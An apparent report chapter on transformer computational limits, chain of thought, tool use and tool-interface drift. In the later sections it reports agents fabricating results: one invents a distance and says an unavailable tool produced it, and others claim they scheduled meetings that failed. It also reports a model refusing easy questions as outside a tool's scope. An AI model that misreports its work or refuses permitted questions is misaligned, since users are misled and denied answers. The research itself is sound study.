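Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list of numbers representing each position in the text, using information from the positions before it. A longer prompt adds positions to every layer but doesn't add layers. A model with L layers therefore applies at most L updates in a row before producing its next token, whether the question is 2 + 2 or the product of two twenty-digit numbers.

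A model can get round this by writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought). As He, Fan and colleagues explain in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), each token the model writes goes back in as input, so writing T tokens sends information through the layers T times in a row. A model that writes out its working can use each partial result in the next step, while one told to give only the product must choose the first digit after a single pass. Filler such as a row of dots adds positions to each layer, but its content is fixed in advance, so it can't carry new results forward to later steps.

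### What a single pass can express

Theorists study the limits of a single pass by comparing transformers with circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output bit, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by constant-depth circuits whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can read any number of bits, so majority gates can count within a single layer.

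Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such circuits can simulate any transformer whose internal numbers have at most c log n bits, for some constant c. For a transformer with d layers, the circuit has depth

3 + (9 + 2d₊)d,

where d₊ is the fixed depth needed to add up n numbers. The input length n doesn't appear in the formula, so longer inputs don't get deeper circuits. The assumption about precision is realistic, because log₂ n is only about 20 for a million tokens, and real models calculate with numbers of roughly that many bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

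A single pass can therefore solve only problems in TC0, but multiplication is one of them. A circuit can compute all the digit products at once, since none depends on another, and then add the n shifted rows. Majority gates can count the ones in every column simultaneously, and known constructions resolve the carries in a constant number of further layers. Constant-depth threshold circuits exist even for division and for multiplying together a list of numbers.

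The simulation theorem shows that transformers can do no more than TC0 circuits, but not whether they can do as much. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers with log n precision can simulate any TC0 circuit if they are given enough pause tokens, which are blank positions added to the input that serve as the circuit's gates. But the construction allows different parameters and position codes for each input length. It shows that some transformer can multiply twenty-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps, but not that a given released model can.

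Results of this kind describe how the computation must grow with n, so they can't predict how well a model does on numbers of a particular size. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) warns against using them to judge a finite model at, for instance, n = 36.

### Problems that resist parallel work

Suppose someone rotates a dodecahedron, a solid with twelve identical faces, a hundred times and asks which of its 60 possible orientations it ends up in. The dodecahedron's rotations form a group called A₅, and this question is an instance of the "word problem" for A₅. The order of the rotations matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough.

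A circuit can combine neighbouring rotations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes log₂ n rounds, or seven for 128 rotations, so the problem is in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows like log n and whose gates read two bits each. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. The word problem for A₅ is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, no constant-depth circuit solves it for every n, and neither does a single pass of any transformer.

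Most kinds of update are easier to track than this. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates by what a program does to its variables. Setting x to 4 once, overwriting it with a new value, and adding 5 to it (wrapping round at some maximum) all lead to problems in TC0. Swapping x and y can lead to problems as hard as A₅. The paper proves that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, one idealised type of transformer with log n precision can track the first three kinds but not swaps.

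Nobody has proved that the classes differ. The open-problem page *TC0 wires* listed the question as unsolved on 10 August 2026, and the state-tracking paper still treated the separation as an assumption in November. The known lower bounds are weak. A threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^{1+c^{−d}} connections, with c ≈ 2.41, to tell whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones. For a million bits and a depth of ten, that is about 0.2% more than n. Proving a bound of the same form for one of the hardest problems in NC1, with c arbitrarily close to 1, would prove that the classes differ.

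A possible AI result about circuits wouldn't separate TC0 from NC1 either. According to fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed an argument in a November 2026 OpenAI preprint that any circuit for finding duplicates in a list of n elements needs at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive a. Earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems were only linear. Independent specialists have yet to verify the argument, but even if it holds, finding duplicates is itself in TC0, because a circuit can compare all the pairs at once in constant depth.

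For many tasks, nobody knows whether TC0 circuits can compute them. For example, *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) leaves open whether these circuits can work out prerequisites in a deep hierarchy of school topics.

Even if the classes differ, the limit may only matter for inputs far longer than any used in practice. If each round of pairing took four layers, an 80-layer network could run 20 rounds, enough to combine about a million rotations, so a large model that fails on a dozen must be failing for another reason.

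### What written steps add

Tracking the dodecahedron becomes easy if the model writes down the orientation after every rotation, because each step then needs only the last orientation and the next rotation. Jiashu He and colleagues trained small transformers to do this, and the models scored 100% on sequences of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing among the 60 orientations would give (1.7%).

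Their theory predicts this result. They prove unconditionally that, without the content of its chain, a transformer can do no better on a task than the best constant-depth circuit. They also claim that such circuits can only guess on A₅. This claim must rest on the assumption that the two classes are different, because proving it without that assumption would prove that they are.

How much a chain adds depends on its length. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a very short one doesn't take a model beyond TC0. If the chain has c log₂ n tokens from an alphabet of k symbols, there are only

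k^{c log₂ n} = n^{c log₂ k}

possible chains. A circuit can check all of them at the same time and accept if any valid chain leads to "yes", which adds only two layers.

Longer chains do add power. Write CoT(r(n)) for the yes-or-no questions that a transformer can decide by writing about r(n) tokens, and TIME(t(n)) for those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can decide in about t(n) steps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, build on an earlier result by Merrill and Sabharwal:

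TIME(r(n)) ⊆ CoT(r(n)) ⊆ TIME(r(n)² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

So a transformer can imitate any step-by-step program if it writes roughly one token per step. The square appears because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones, which a Turing machine has to reread. Le and colleagues then prove that, for any reasonable r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^{1+ε}).

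For example, some problems that a transformer can solve with n^{1.01} tokens are impossible with n.

The proof pads the inputs with meaningless symbols. Suppose that going from r(n) to r(n)^{1+ε} tokens did not let transformers solve any more problems. Take a problem that needs slightly more tokens, r(n)^{1+2ε}, and pad every input to a length N at which this number equals r(N)^{1+ε}. By assumption, a transformer can solve the padded problem with only r(N) tokens. Another transformer can write the padding itself and solve the original problem the same way, so going up to r(n)^{1+2ε} tokens doesn't help either. Repeating the argument would show that no polynomial increase helps, which contradicts the known fact that computers can solve more problems with much more time.

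Chains of thought don't make every computation practical. *Seeing vs. Counting* notes that polynomially many tokens are enough to simulate any circuit of polynomial size but, under standard assumptions, not to solve the hardest counting problems, known as #P-complete. The method also matters. A matching is a set of lines in a diagram that share no endpoints. If a matching covers all the points in a 36-point diagram, it has 18 lines, and any subset of those lines is also a matching, so the diagram has at least 2¹⁸ = 262,144 matchings. A model that tried to count them by listing them would run out of room, even where a quicker method exists.

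Real reasoning models also depend on their written reasoning. Jiashu He and colleagues let four open models finish reasoning about the problems in MATH-500, replaced the reasoning with filler, and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3 32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling the tokens did as much damage as removing all of it. By the time the reasoning ends, some sentence usually states the answer, and the model only has to find it. Some of the loss from filler may occur because models don't normally answer after a page of it, but leaving the reasoning empty had a similar effect.

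### What training finds

Wang and colleagues base their claim about arithmetic mainly on *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023). GPT-4 then got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. A GPT-3 model trained specifically on multiplication did almost perfectly on problems of the sizes it had seen, but failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data and had not learned a general procedure. Those models are long out of date, and the experiments measured what training had produced, which may fall well short of what the weights could do.

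An experiment by Jiashu He and colleagues shows that training can miss a constant-depth solution even when one exists. It used the group A₄ × Z₅. Like A₅, this group has 60 elements and order matters in it, but its word problem is in TC0, so a constant-depth solution exists. Small transformers that wrote no intermediate steps still got only a quarter of the answers right on sequences of 128 elements. Counting how often each element occurs narrows the answer to four candidates, and guessing among them would give the same score, so training found only the counting part of the solution.

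Multiplication presents a similar difficulty. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at zero. Column k of the product is

Σ_{i+j=k} aᵢbⱼ + (the carry from column k − 1).

When two twenty-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle column adds up 20 products and a carry that can depend on every column to its right. Changing the last digit of one number can therefore change the first digit of the answer. For example, 3333 × 3 is 9999, but 3334 × 3 is 10002. A model that writes the answer from left to right needs the carries before it has written any of the columns that produce them.

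*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a transformer that did learn to multiply. It was trained with implicit chain of thought, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them until the model answers directly. The researchers found that this network combined the distant digits correctly. Ordinary training, which only rewards predicting the next token, doesn't push a model towards such long-range connections. In a simple example, the researchers overcame this problem by building a suitable preference into the training.

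*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is not a long-range problem. In long multiplication, each step involves two digits and a carry, all close together on the page. On this view, the distances come from writing the numbers in a single line. Five other types of network, including the transformer, failed when given the usual layout. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that suitable weights for multiplication exist and could be learned with a different layout or training signal.

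More layers also help. Jiashu He and colleagues trained transformers to track A₅ without writing anything, giving them the correct running result at every position so that lack of guidance couldn't explain a failure. The model tracked about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight, so each doubling of depth nearly quadrupled the number of rotations it could track.

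The researchers also trained models to write down only every k-th orientation, and these models did no better than guessing for any k above 1. Their theory doesn't predict this result, although they take it as support. A four-layer network that can follow 30 rotations in one pass has enough depth to combine two rotations between written steps, so training again seems to have missed a solution that the network could implement.

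A procedure that a model has learned may not carry over to longer inputs. In the state-tracking study, transformers with 275 million weights were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 variable assignments. They learned to handle overwritten variables at those lengths, but accuracy fell on longer sequences, at about ten times the training length for one version and as soon as sequences exceeded the training length for another. They didn't fully learn swaps at any length. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that carries a running summary from token to token, learned swaps and stayed accurate on the easier kinds of update up to 64,000 assignments. Those easier kinds are all in TC0, so its lead on them can't be explained by transformers being unable to do them in principle.

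### Slips in long calculations

A model that has learned a method for multiplication must still carry out every step correctly. Long multiplication of two twenty-digit numbers takes 20 × 20 = 400 single-digit products. If each is right with probability p and the errors are independent, all 400 are right with probability p⁴⁰⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that 400 steps are all right | Steps before the chance of a perfect run falls to half |
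|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.8% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 67% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 96% | 6,931 |

The additions and carries bring the number of steps to roughly 800, which lowers the chance of getting every step right from 67% to about 45%. For a 99% chance of getting all 400 products right, the model would have to make no more than about one error in 40,000 steps. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the model finish calculations ten times as long with the same chance of success, so a small improvement on a test of single steps can mean a large one on long tasks. If a model with 99.9% accuracy also checked its work and fixed nine of every ten slips, its chance of getting 400 steps right would rise from 67% to 96%.

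Errors in a long computation are often not independent, though it is convenient to assume they are. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts for a long running sum, so that only the execution could go wrong. The models were more likely to make a mistake when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

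Jiashu He and colleagues tested large models on A₅. They described the 60 orientations in words and supplied a table of what every rotation does to each of them, so the task was to look up one entry after another. Even with its full reasoning, Qwen3 32B got only 62% of the sequences right with four rotations and 29% with eight. If the errors were independent, its accuracy per rotation would be about 89% in the shorter sequences and 86% in the longer ones. Beyond eight rotations, none of the Qwen3 models scored above 7.5%. A written chain of thought makes the task possible in theory, so these models failed at carrying it out.

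Newer models get much further before they fail. The state-tracking study asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to state the final values of variables after a series of assignments. All four did well when assignments only set or overwrote a value. On self-referential updates and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The models presumably had no code interpreter, since a few lines of code would solve any of these problems. The strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, weren't tested and may handle longer inputs.

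Self-referential updates are in TC0, so even a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ wouldn't explain why models fail on them. Smaller pretrained models in the same study did far better on sequences laid out like a familiar benchmark than on the same sequences written as spreadsheet operations, so some failures on a test of computation can come from unfamiliar wording or layout.

The way small errors accumulate also helps clarify a dispute from 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, and accuracy dropped to zero beyond a certain point. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where moving a stack of n discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete the puzzle without error 77% of the time with eight discs, 36% with ten and 2%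 with twelve. The overall score can therefore seem to collapse even when accuracy per move stays the same.

Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, also objected that listing every move could exceed the models' output limits and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models could write one. These objections weaken the conclusion that the models couldn't reason about the puzzles, but they don't explain why the Apple team found that models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, even though they had room to write more. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse either, which again suggests trouble with execution.

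### How much of the coverage ceiling's computation claim survives

Wang and colleagues claim that a fixed network can't compute answers that need more precision than any feasible weights can provide. Read literally, this is true by definition, so the claim depends on its two examples, exact multi-digit arithmetic and formal symbolic verification, and neither supports it well.

For arithmetic, the authors rely on experiments like those of Dziri and colleagues and on "formal circuit-depth or approximation lower bounds". The experiments show what particular training runs achieved. The circuit bounds don't rule out multiplication, because it is in TC0. The transformer trained with implicit chain of thought shows that suitable weights can exist and that training can reach them, at least for the sizes it handled.

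The definition of the ceiling is a problem here as well, because it requires only that some feasible weights give the right answer to a particular input. A network that always prints the same number meets that requirement for any multiplication with that answer. For the definition to be meaningful here, the same weights must handle every input of a given length. The information argument that supported the claim about missing facts doesn't apply, because the two numbers in the question already determine their product.

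Formal verification is also a poor example. In a fully written-out formal proof, each line follows from a limited number of earlier lines by a simple rule, so a network can check all the lines at once and combine the results with a single AND. Jiashu He and colleagues point out that this checking needs only constant depth. Checking becomes hard when the proof skips steps that the checker has to reconstruct.

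If TC0 and NC1 differ, which is unproved, no transformer that answers in a fixed number of passes can solve the word problem for A₅ at every length, whatever its weights. A few gradient steps at test time don't change this, because they alter the weights and add only a fixed number of passes. The limit applies only to inherently sequential problems, and a model can avoid it by writing out its steps.

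Every model so far has had some length beyond which its calculations become unreliable. That length depends on the model's training, how it lays out the problem and how much it writes, and it has grown with newer models. By contrast, no amount of training on old text will reveal who won a later election. It still makes sense to give a twenty-digit multiplication to a calculator, because a calculator is more reliable and costs less, and a single unnoticed slip ruins the answer.

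## Handing computation to tools, and what happens when the tools change

A language model that can call a calculator still has to decide to use it, enter the right numbers and report the result correctly.

### What happens in a tool call

1. The prompt lists the available tools. Each definition gives the tool's name, a description and the arguments it accepts. Many systems supply these definitions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs.
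2. The model recognises that a tool would help and begins to write a call instead of an answer. The call is ordinary generated text in a fixed format.
3. The model translates the problem into arguments, such as two numbers for a calculator, or into a short program for a code interpreter.
4. The software around the model detects the call, pauses the model and runs the tool.
5. The software adds the result to the prompt, where the model can read it.
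6. The model continues from there, either by answering or by making another call.

Only the fourth step takes place outside the network, so a tool removes execution errors but not errors in the other steps. Suppose a price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%. A program that adds the two changes will make no arithmetic error and return the original price, although the correct answer is 1% lower.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models add pairs of numbers, with 100 pairs for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model without tools became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did better because it usually wrote a short Python script. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't run any code or miscopied the script's output.

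Copying is less risky than calculating, partly because it takes fewer steps. To multiply two twenty-digit numbers with a tool, the model copies 40 digits into the call and about 40 out of the result. If it copies each digit correctly 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, it gets all 80 right 92% of the time. Long multiplication requires 400 single-digit products, and with the same accuracy per product, the model would get them all right 67% of the time.

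### The same model with and without tools

Two projects from 2023 established the method. Gao and colleagues' program-aided language models (PAL) wrote their reasoning as Python programs and left the calculation to an interpreter. Schick and colleagues' Toolformer learned to insert tool calls into its text by training on examples in which the tool's result made the following words easier to predict. More recently, according to *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026), developers have used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer is correct.

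A model with an interpreter both reasons in code and has that code run for it, so comparing it with a model that reasons in prose doesn't show which difference matters. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by testing six models on 1,113 problems in arithmetic, sorting, graph search and similar tasks. The models got 17.2% right when they reasoned in prose and 17.4% when they wrote a Python program and worked through it themselves. Running the same programs in Python raised this to 48.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from execution.

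Let C be the event that a program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Let e be the probability that the model gets such a program wrong when it works through it, and let r be the probability that it reaches the right answer although the program fails. The advantage of running the program is then

P(C) · e − P(not C) · r = 33.1% − 1.6% = 31.5%.

Even with Python, the models got 51% of the answers wrong, because the program contained a mistake or didn't run. They rarely rescued a faulty program by working through it. Most of these models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini, though Tong and colleagues report broadly similar results from a more limited test of frontier models.

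Newer models can still gain a lot. *Era by Eon* (2026) includes 27 questions about a company whose answers have to be computed. GPT-6 Astra answered 8 correctly without code and 24 with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 1 to 22. The older DeepSeek-V3.2 went from one to none. These runs used different agent programs with and without code, so code may not explain the whole difference. (An agent is a model that works through a series of tool calls.)

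In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of 100 research-level mathematics questions without an interpreter and 90 with one, though the second run also used a higher effort setting. Without the interpreter, it often used up its whole token budget on repeated web searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions.

Handing computation to code adds little when a model already calculates well. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) tests models on testimony from witnesses who have an incentive to mislead. Code raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 42 points and the scores of o3-mini and GPT-5 by 14 to 19, but it added only 2 to 5 points for two models that already did the arithmetic correctly.

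### Whether tools extend what a model can solve

Lin and Xu (2025) offer a proof in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that tools make new solutions possible. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that assigns each input a random m-bit string and returns that same string every time. A model with access to the oracle can look up the string, while a model without access has to guess. If the model with access produces a particular correct solution with probability p, the other produces it with probability p · 2⁻ᵐ, which is practically zero for large m.

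The proof is valid but has little bearing on computation. Neither the question nor the weights determine the oracle's output, so the string is a fact the model lacks. A Python interpreter, by contrast, returns only what follows from the program and its input. The theory of chains of thought shows that some transformer can imitate any such program by writing roughly one token per step. An interpreter therefore doesn't enlarge the set of problems that transformers could solve in principle, given unlimited text and no errors.

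Lin and Xu's argument about token use is more convincing. They call a strategy feasible under a budget B if the model can carry it out in at most B tokens, including the tool's input and output. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code. Writing out the checks at ten tokens each would take 100 million tokens, far more than the 16,384 allowed in their experiments. So tools mainly reduce the number of tokens a computation takes, but when the length of the text is limited, a method that uses fewer tokens can be the only one that fits.

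The saving is smaller when the model has to type in the data, as it does when it multiplies two long numbers.

They tested Qwen3 8B on 512 hard mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each. A version trained to use Python solved some problems that the text-only model never solved, amounting to 15.4% of the 512. The reverse happened on 1.8%. The text-only model was apparently the original Qwen3 8B without the extra training, so training may explain part of the gap. Python also helped by about 9% on the problems least suited to calculation, where the model could use code to test conjectures. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that code let a model solve a wider range of problems and reason more efficiently.

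### The costs of delegation

Calling a tool takes time, because the model has to wait for the result and then process it. More calls don't necessarily help. When Lin and Xu trained a model to use code earlier, it went from 1.3 to 3.3 rounds of code per problem, with no significant change in accuracy.

Models also call tools they don't need. *SMART* (2025) calls this "tool overuse" and found that it sometimes led to wrong answers on questions the model could answer correctly by itself. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that when every available tool was irrelevant, leading models called one 19.8% of the time, and open-weight models up to 37.5% of the time.

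A tool can make a model less accurate even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions in ten fields, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models got 98.2% right without tools, but only 63.5% when given a related but unnecessary tool, such as one for looking up astronomical data.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For example, it could name the instrument that measures wind speed, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected, so giving a model tools doesn't always cause this problem. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions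 raised Flash-Lite to 64.4%, but made some models less likely to use tools when they needed them.

Delegating computation to tools makes sense for long or exact calculations, where the model is likely to make an error and the code is short. It makes less sense for questions the model already answers reliably. Delegation also makes the system depend on an interface that someone else can change.

### How tools change after a model's release

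In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked tools that models reach through MCP. They tested remote servers from 1,869 projects every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. They also examined 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

These changes are a form of distribution shift for a fixed-weight model, because the tools it is given differ from those in its training data, and sometimes from those it used earlier in the same conversation. Liu and colleagues simulated such changes on 123 servers. Task success fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones had little effect.

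### OpenAgent: four tiers of change

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these changes in a controlled setting called OpenAgent, which they presented at the ICML conference. They built a sandbox with twelve tools for looking up places in Beijing, measuring distances and finding ticket prices. They replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings so that an agent could not answer from memory. To get a place's coordinates from its phone number, for instance, the agent had to look up the name first and then use it to find the coordinates.

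Researchers trained two agents from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 6,050 examples and tested them on 880. One learned by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of successful tool use. The other learned by reinforcement learning, making its own tool calls and receiving a reward of 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the correct format. They then changed the environment in ways neither agent had encountered in training.

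The four tiers make progressively deeper changes. The perception tier changes the wording of questions and tool definitions, and the interaction tier changes what the tools return. The reasoning tier changes a tool's rules or the order in which the agent must call the tools. The internalization tier tests whether the agent can apply its method to a new subject and recognise an impossible task.

The table shows accuracy in percent at the end of training. Where the researchers altered several tools one at a time, the figure is an average.

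| Tier | Change | Fine-tuned agent | Reinforcement-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| 1. Perception | Irrelevant text added to the question | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| 1. Perception | Tool renamed with synonyms | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| 1. Perception | Tool name replaced by a random code | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| 1. Perception | Familiar name kept, but the description rules out its old use | 49.8 | 68.7 |
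| 2. Interaction | Results in a new format | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| 2. Interaction | Tool returns nothing | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| 2. Interaction | Tool returns an error | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| 2. Interaction | Error message names a replacement tool | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| 3. Reasoning | Discount rule changed | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| 3. Reasoning | Order of the tools reversed | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| 4. Internalization | Same structure, but medical facilities instead of places | 59.2 | 87.8 |

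The reinforcement-trained agent handled most tool changes much better than the fine-tuned agent, especially when an error message included instructions. In one example, the distance tool began requiring mode 3 and returned an error message with that instruction. The reinforcement-trained agent repeated the call with mode 3, while the fine-tuned agent misread the message as something unrelated and looked up a phone number.

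Lv and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned agent had learned to follow a fixed sequence, because every tool call in its demonstrations had succeeded. The other agent had made mistakes during training and lost reward when it ignored the tool's response.

The agent trained with reinforcement learning was, however, worse at ignoring irrelevant text in a question, and both agents did badly when the order of the tools changed. Both also relied on familiar tool names even when the descriptions had changed. In one run, according to its description, the distance tool now returned only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing connections. The agent called it anyway and gave the test value as its answer.

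An agent can also read a new rule and then fail to apply it. The fine-tuned agent correctly stated that a ticket's discounted price of 18.8 was now 0.1 times the original. It then wrote that 18.8 / 0.1 = 94.0, when the answer is 188. Dividing by 0.2 gives 94, and another tool had used that factor in training.

The detailed results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that agents become less robust as training continues. When the ticket-price tool kept its name but changed its purpose, the reinforcement-trained agent retained 82% of its normal accuracy after 40 training steps and 70% after 280. The fine-tuned agent improved, from 32% after 200 steps to 50% after 800.

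### Fabricated answers after fatal errors

In the last tier, some tasks were impossible because a necessary tool had failed and no other tool could replace it, so the right response was to refuse. The Qwen model refused in 12.2% of cases before fine-tuning and in 0.2% after 800 steps of it.

When the distance tool was unavailable, the fine-tuned agent answered a request for a distance with 10,343.2 metres and claimed to have calculated this with the tool. The reinforcement-trained agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but answered with an assumed distance of 10,000 metres. In another run, it correctly refused.

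The fine-tuned agent's answer is more dangerous because it gives the user a precise number and a false account of where it came from. The other agent says that it is guessing, though a program that reads only the final answer would miss this. Neither kind of training gave the agents a reason to refuse, because the demonstrations contained no refusals and the reward was designed as if every problem had an answer.

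### Training on disturbances

Lv and colleagues' remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, adds such problems to the training data. If D is the set of clean demonstrations and G(D) the set of disturbed ones, the new training set is

(1 − α)D ∪ αG(D),

with α = 0.3, so about 30% of the examples contain a disturbance. In some, a tool returns an unexpected message and the agent corrects its call. In others, the tool fails for good and the agent refuses. The rest rename tools and reword their descriptions.

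The next table shows the hardest task in each tier. The figures for the first three tiers are percentage changes relative to accuracy on unchanged tasks. For example, a loss of 50.4% in the first tier means accuracy fell from 82.3% to 40.8%.

| Training | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4: correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2 |
| 200 steps, clean data | −67.7 | −48.2 | −39.9 | 0.3 |
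| 200 steps, with disturbances | +28.6 | +26.5 | +22.7 | 99.3 |
| 400 steps, clean data | −53.9 | −45.4 | −32.5 | 0.0 |
| 400 steps, with disturbances | +5.6 | +4.9 | −2.8 | 97.8 |
| 600 steps, clean data | −51.3 | −46.4 | −33.0 | 0.1 |
| 600 steps, with disturbances | −2.5 | −2.9 | −10.7 | 99.6 |
| 800 steps, clean data | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| 800 steps, with disturbances | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

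After 800 steps, training on the disturbed examples had removed most of the losses and raised correct refusals from almost none to almost all. The large gains at 200 steps probably reflect a low baseline, since the agent trained on clean data had reached only 65.6% on unchanged tasks by then.

Some of the summary's figures are hard to reconcile with the detailed results. The hardest task in the third tier is supposed to be the reversed tool order, but the losses given for it on clean data match those for the move to medical facilities. Reversing the order actually reduced the fine-tuned agent's accuracy by 51.8% after 800 steps, so it is unclear how much the remedy helps with this task. In the second tier, the largest loss from redirection to another tool is 40.6% in the detailed results but 45.3% in the summary.

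The agent mostly learned to handle only the kind of disturbance it was trained on. After training on fatal errors alone, it refused 99.2% of impossible tasks but still had a loss of 36.5% in the second tier. Training on unexpected messages alone cut that loss to 3.2%, but the agent refused only 1.7% of impossible tasks. The researchers kept the exact test variations out of training but trained on the same broad kinds of problem that they tested, so the results don't show that the method prepares an agent for a kind of change its developers didn't anticipate.

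The model is also small, and the twelve tidy tools are much simpler than a real company's software. When Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service and retrained the agents, they saw the same patterns, which suggests that the failures aren't just a product of the sandbox. But perturbation-augmented fine-tuning has to happen before the weights are fixed, so a company that rents a finished model can't use it when a supplier later renames a tool.

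### Checking calls without retraining

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) describes a remedy that doesn't change the weights. After the model writes a call, a program checks that the tool exists and that the call contains the required fields in the right structure. If the check fails, the model receives a list of the errors and a short description of the tool, and tries again. If the model didn't name a tool, it first gets another chance to choose one.

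One study tested Qwen3.5-9B after renaming parameters, adding outdated examples to tool descriptions and adding similar tools to the list. The extra tools caused most of the damage. Adding checks raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on one benchmark and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another. Simply running the model again raised it to only 72.7% and 61.0%, so most of the gain didn't come from having a second attempt. Repairs used 33% more tokens on the first benchmark and 47% more on the second, where they also added about 3.5 seconds per question on average in a timed run.

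The check catches only calls that break a rule a program can test. Almost all the failures caused by these changes broke such a rule, but other changes leave an outdated call looking valid. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar service that renamed its "attendees" field to "guests". An agent that had used the old version kept writing "attendees", even though the current definition listed "guests". The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting without participants. The agent then told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

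Across six models, agents with experience of a tool's old version did worse than agents with no experience. In one set of tests, the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning. For example, it listed priority as 1 to 4 without saying which was highest. Agents new to the task succeeded 63% of the time, those with experience of the current version 100%, and those with outdated experience 23%. Complete documentation didn't solve the problem, because experienced agents rarely looked at it. In those tests, the agent reported success at the end of 347 of the 348 failed runs.

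Telling the agent that the service had changed barely helped. Telling it to read the documentation worked only if that instruction was next to the user's request and the documentation contained the answer. Having the agent read back the stored result after each change worked, but it took more than twice as many model calls.

Services could prevent some of these failures by rejecting fields they don't recognise. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which four out of five production interfaces accepted an undeclared field without an error. Agents notice explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values, according to research cited in *Accepted but Wrong* (2026). But rejecting unknown fields can't catch every change. If priority 1 used to be the highest and is now the lowest, a call with priority 1 is still valid, and only reading back the stored task would reveal the mistake.

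## Several shifts at once

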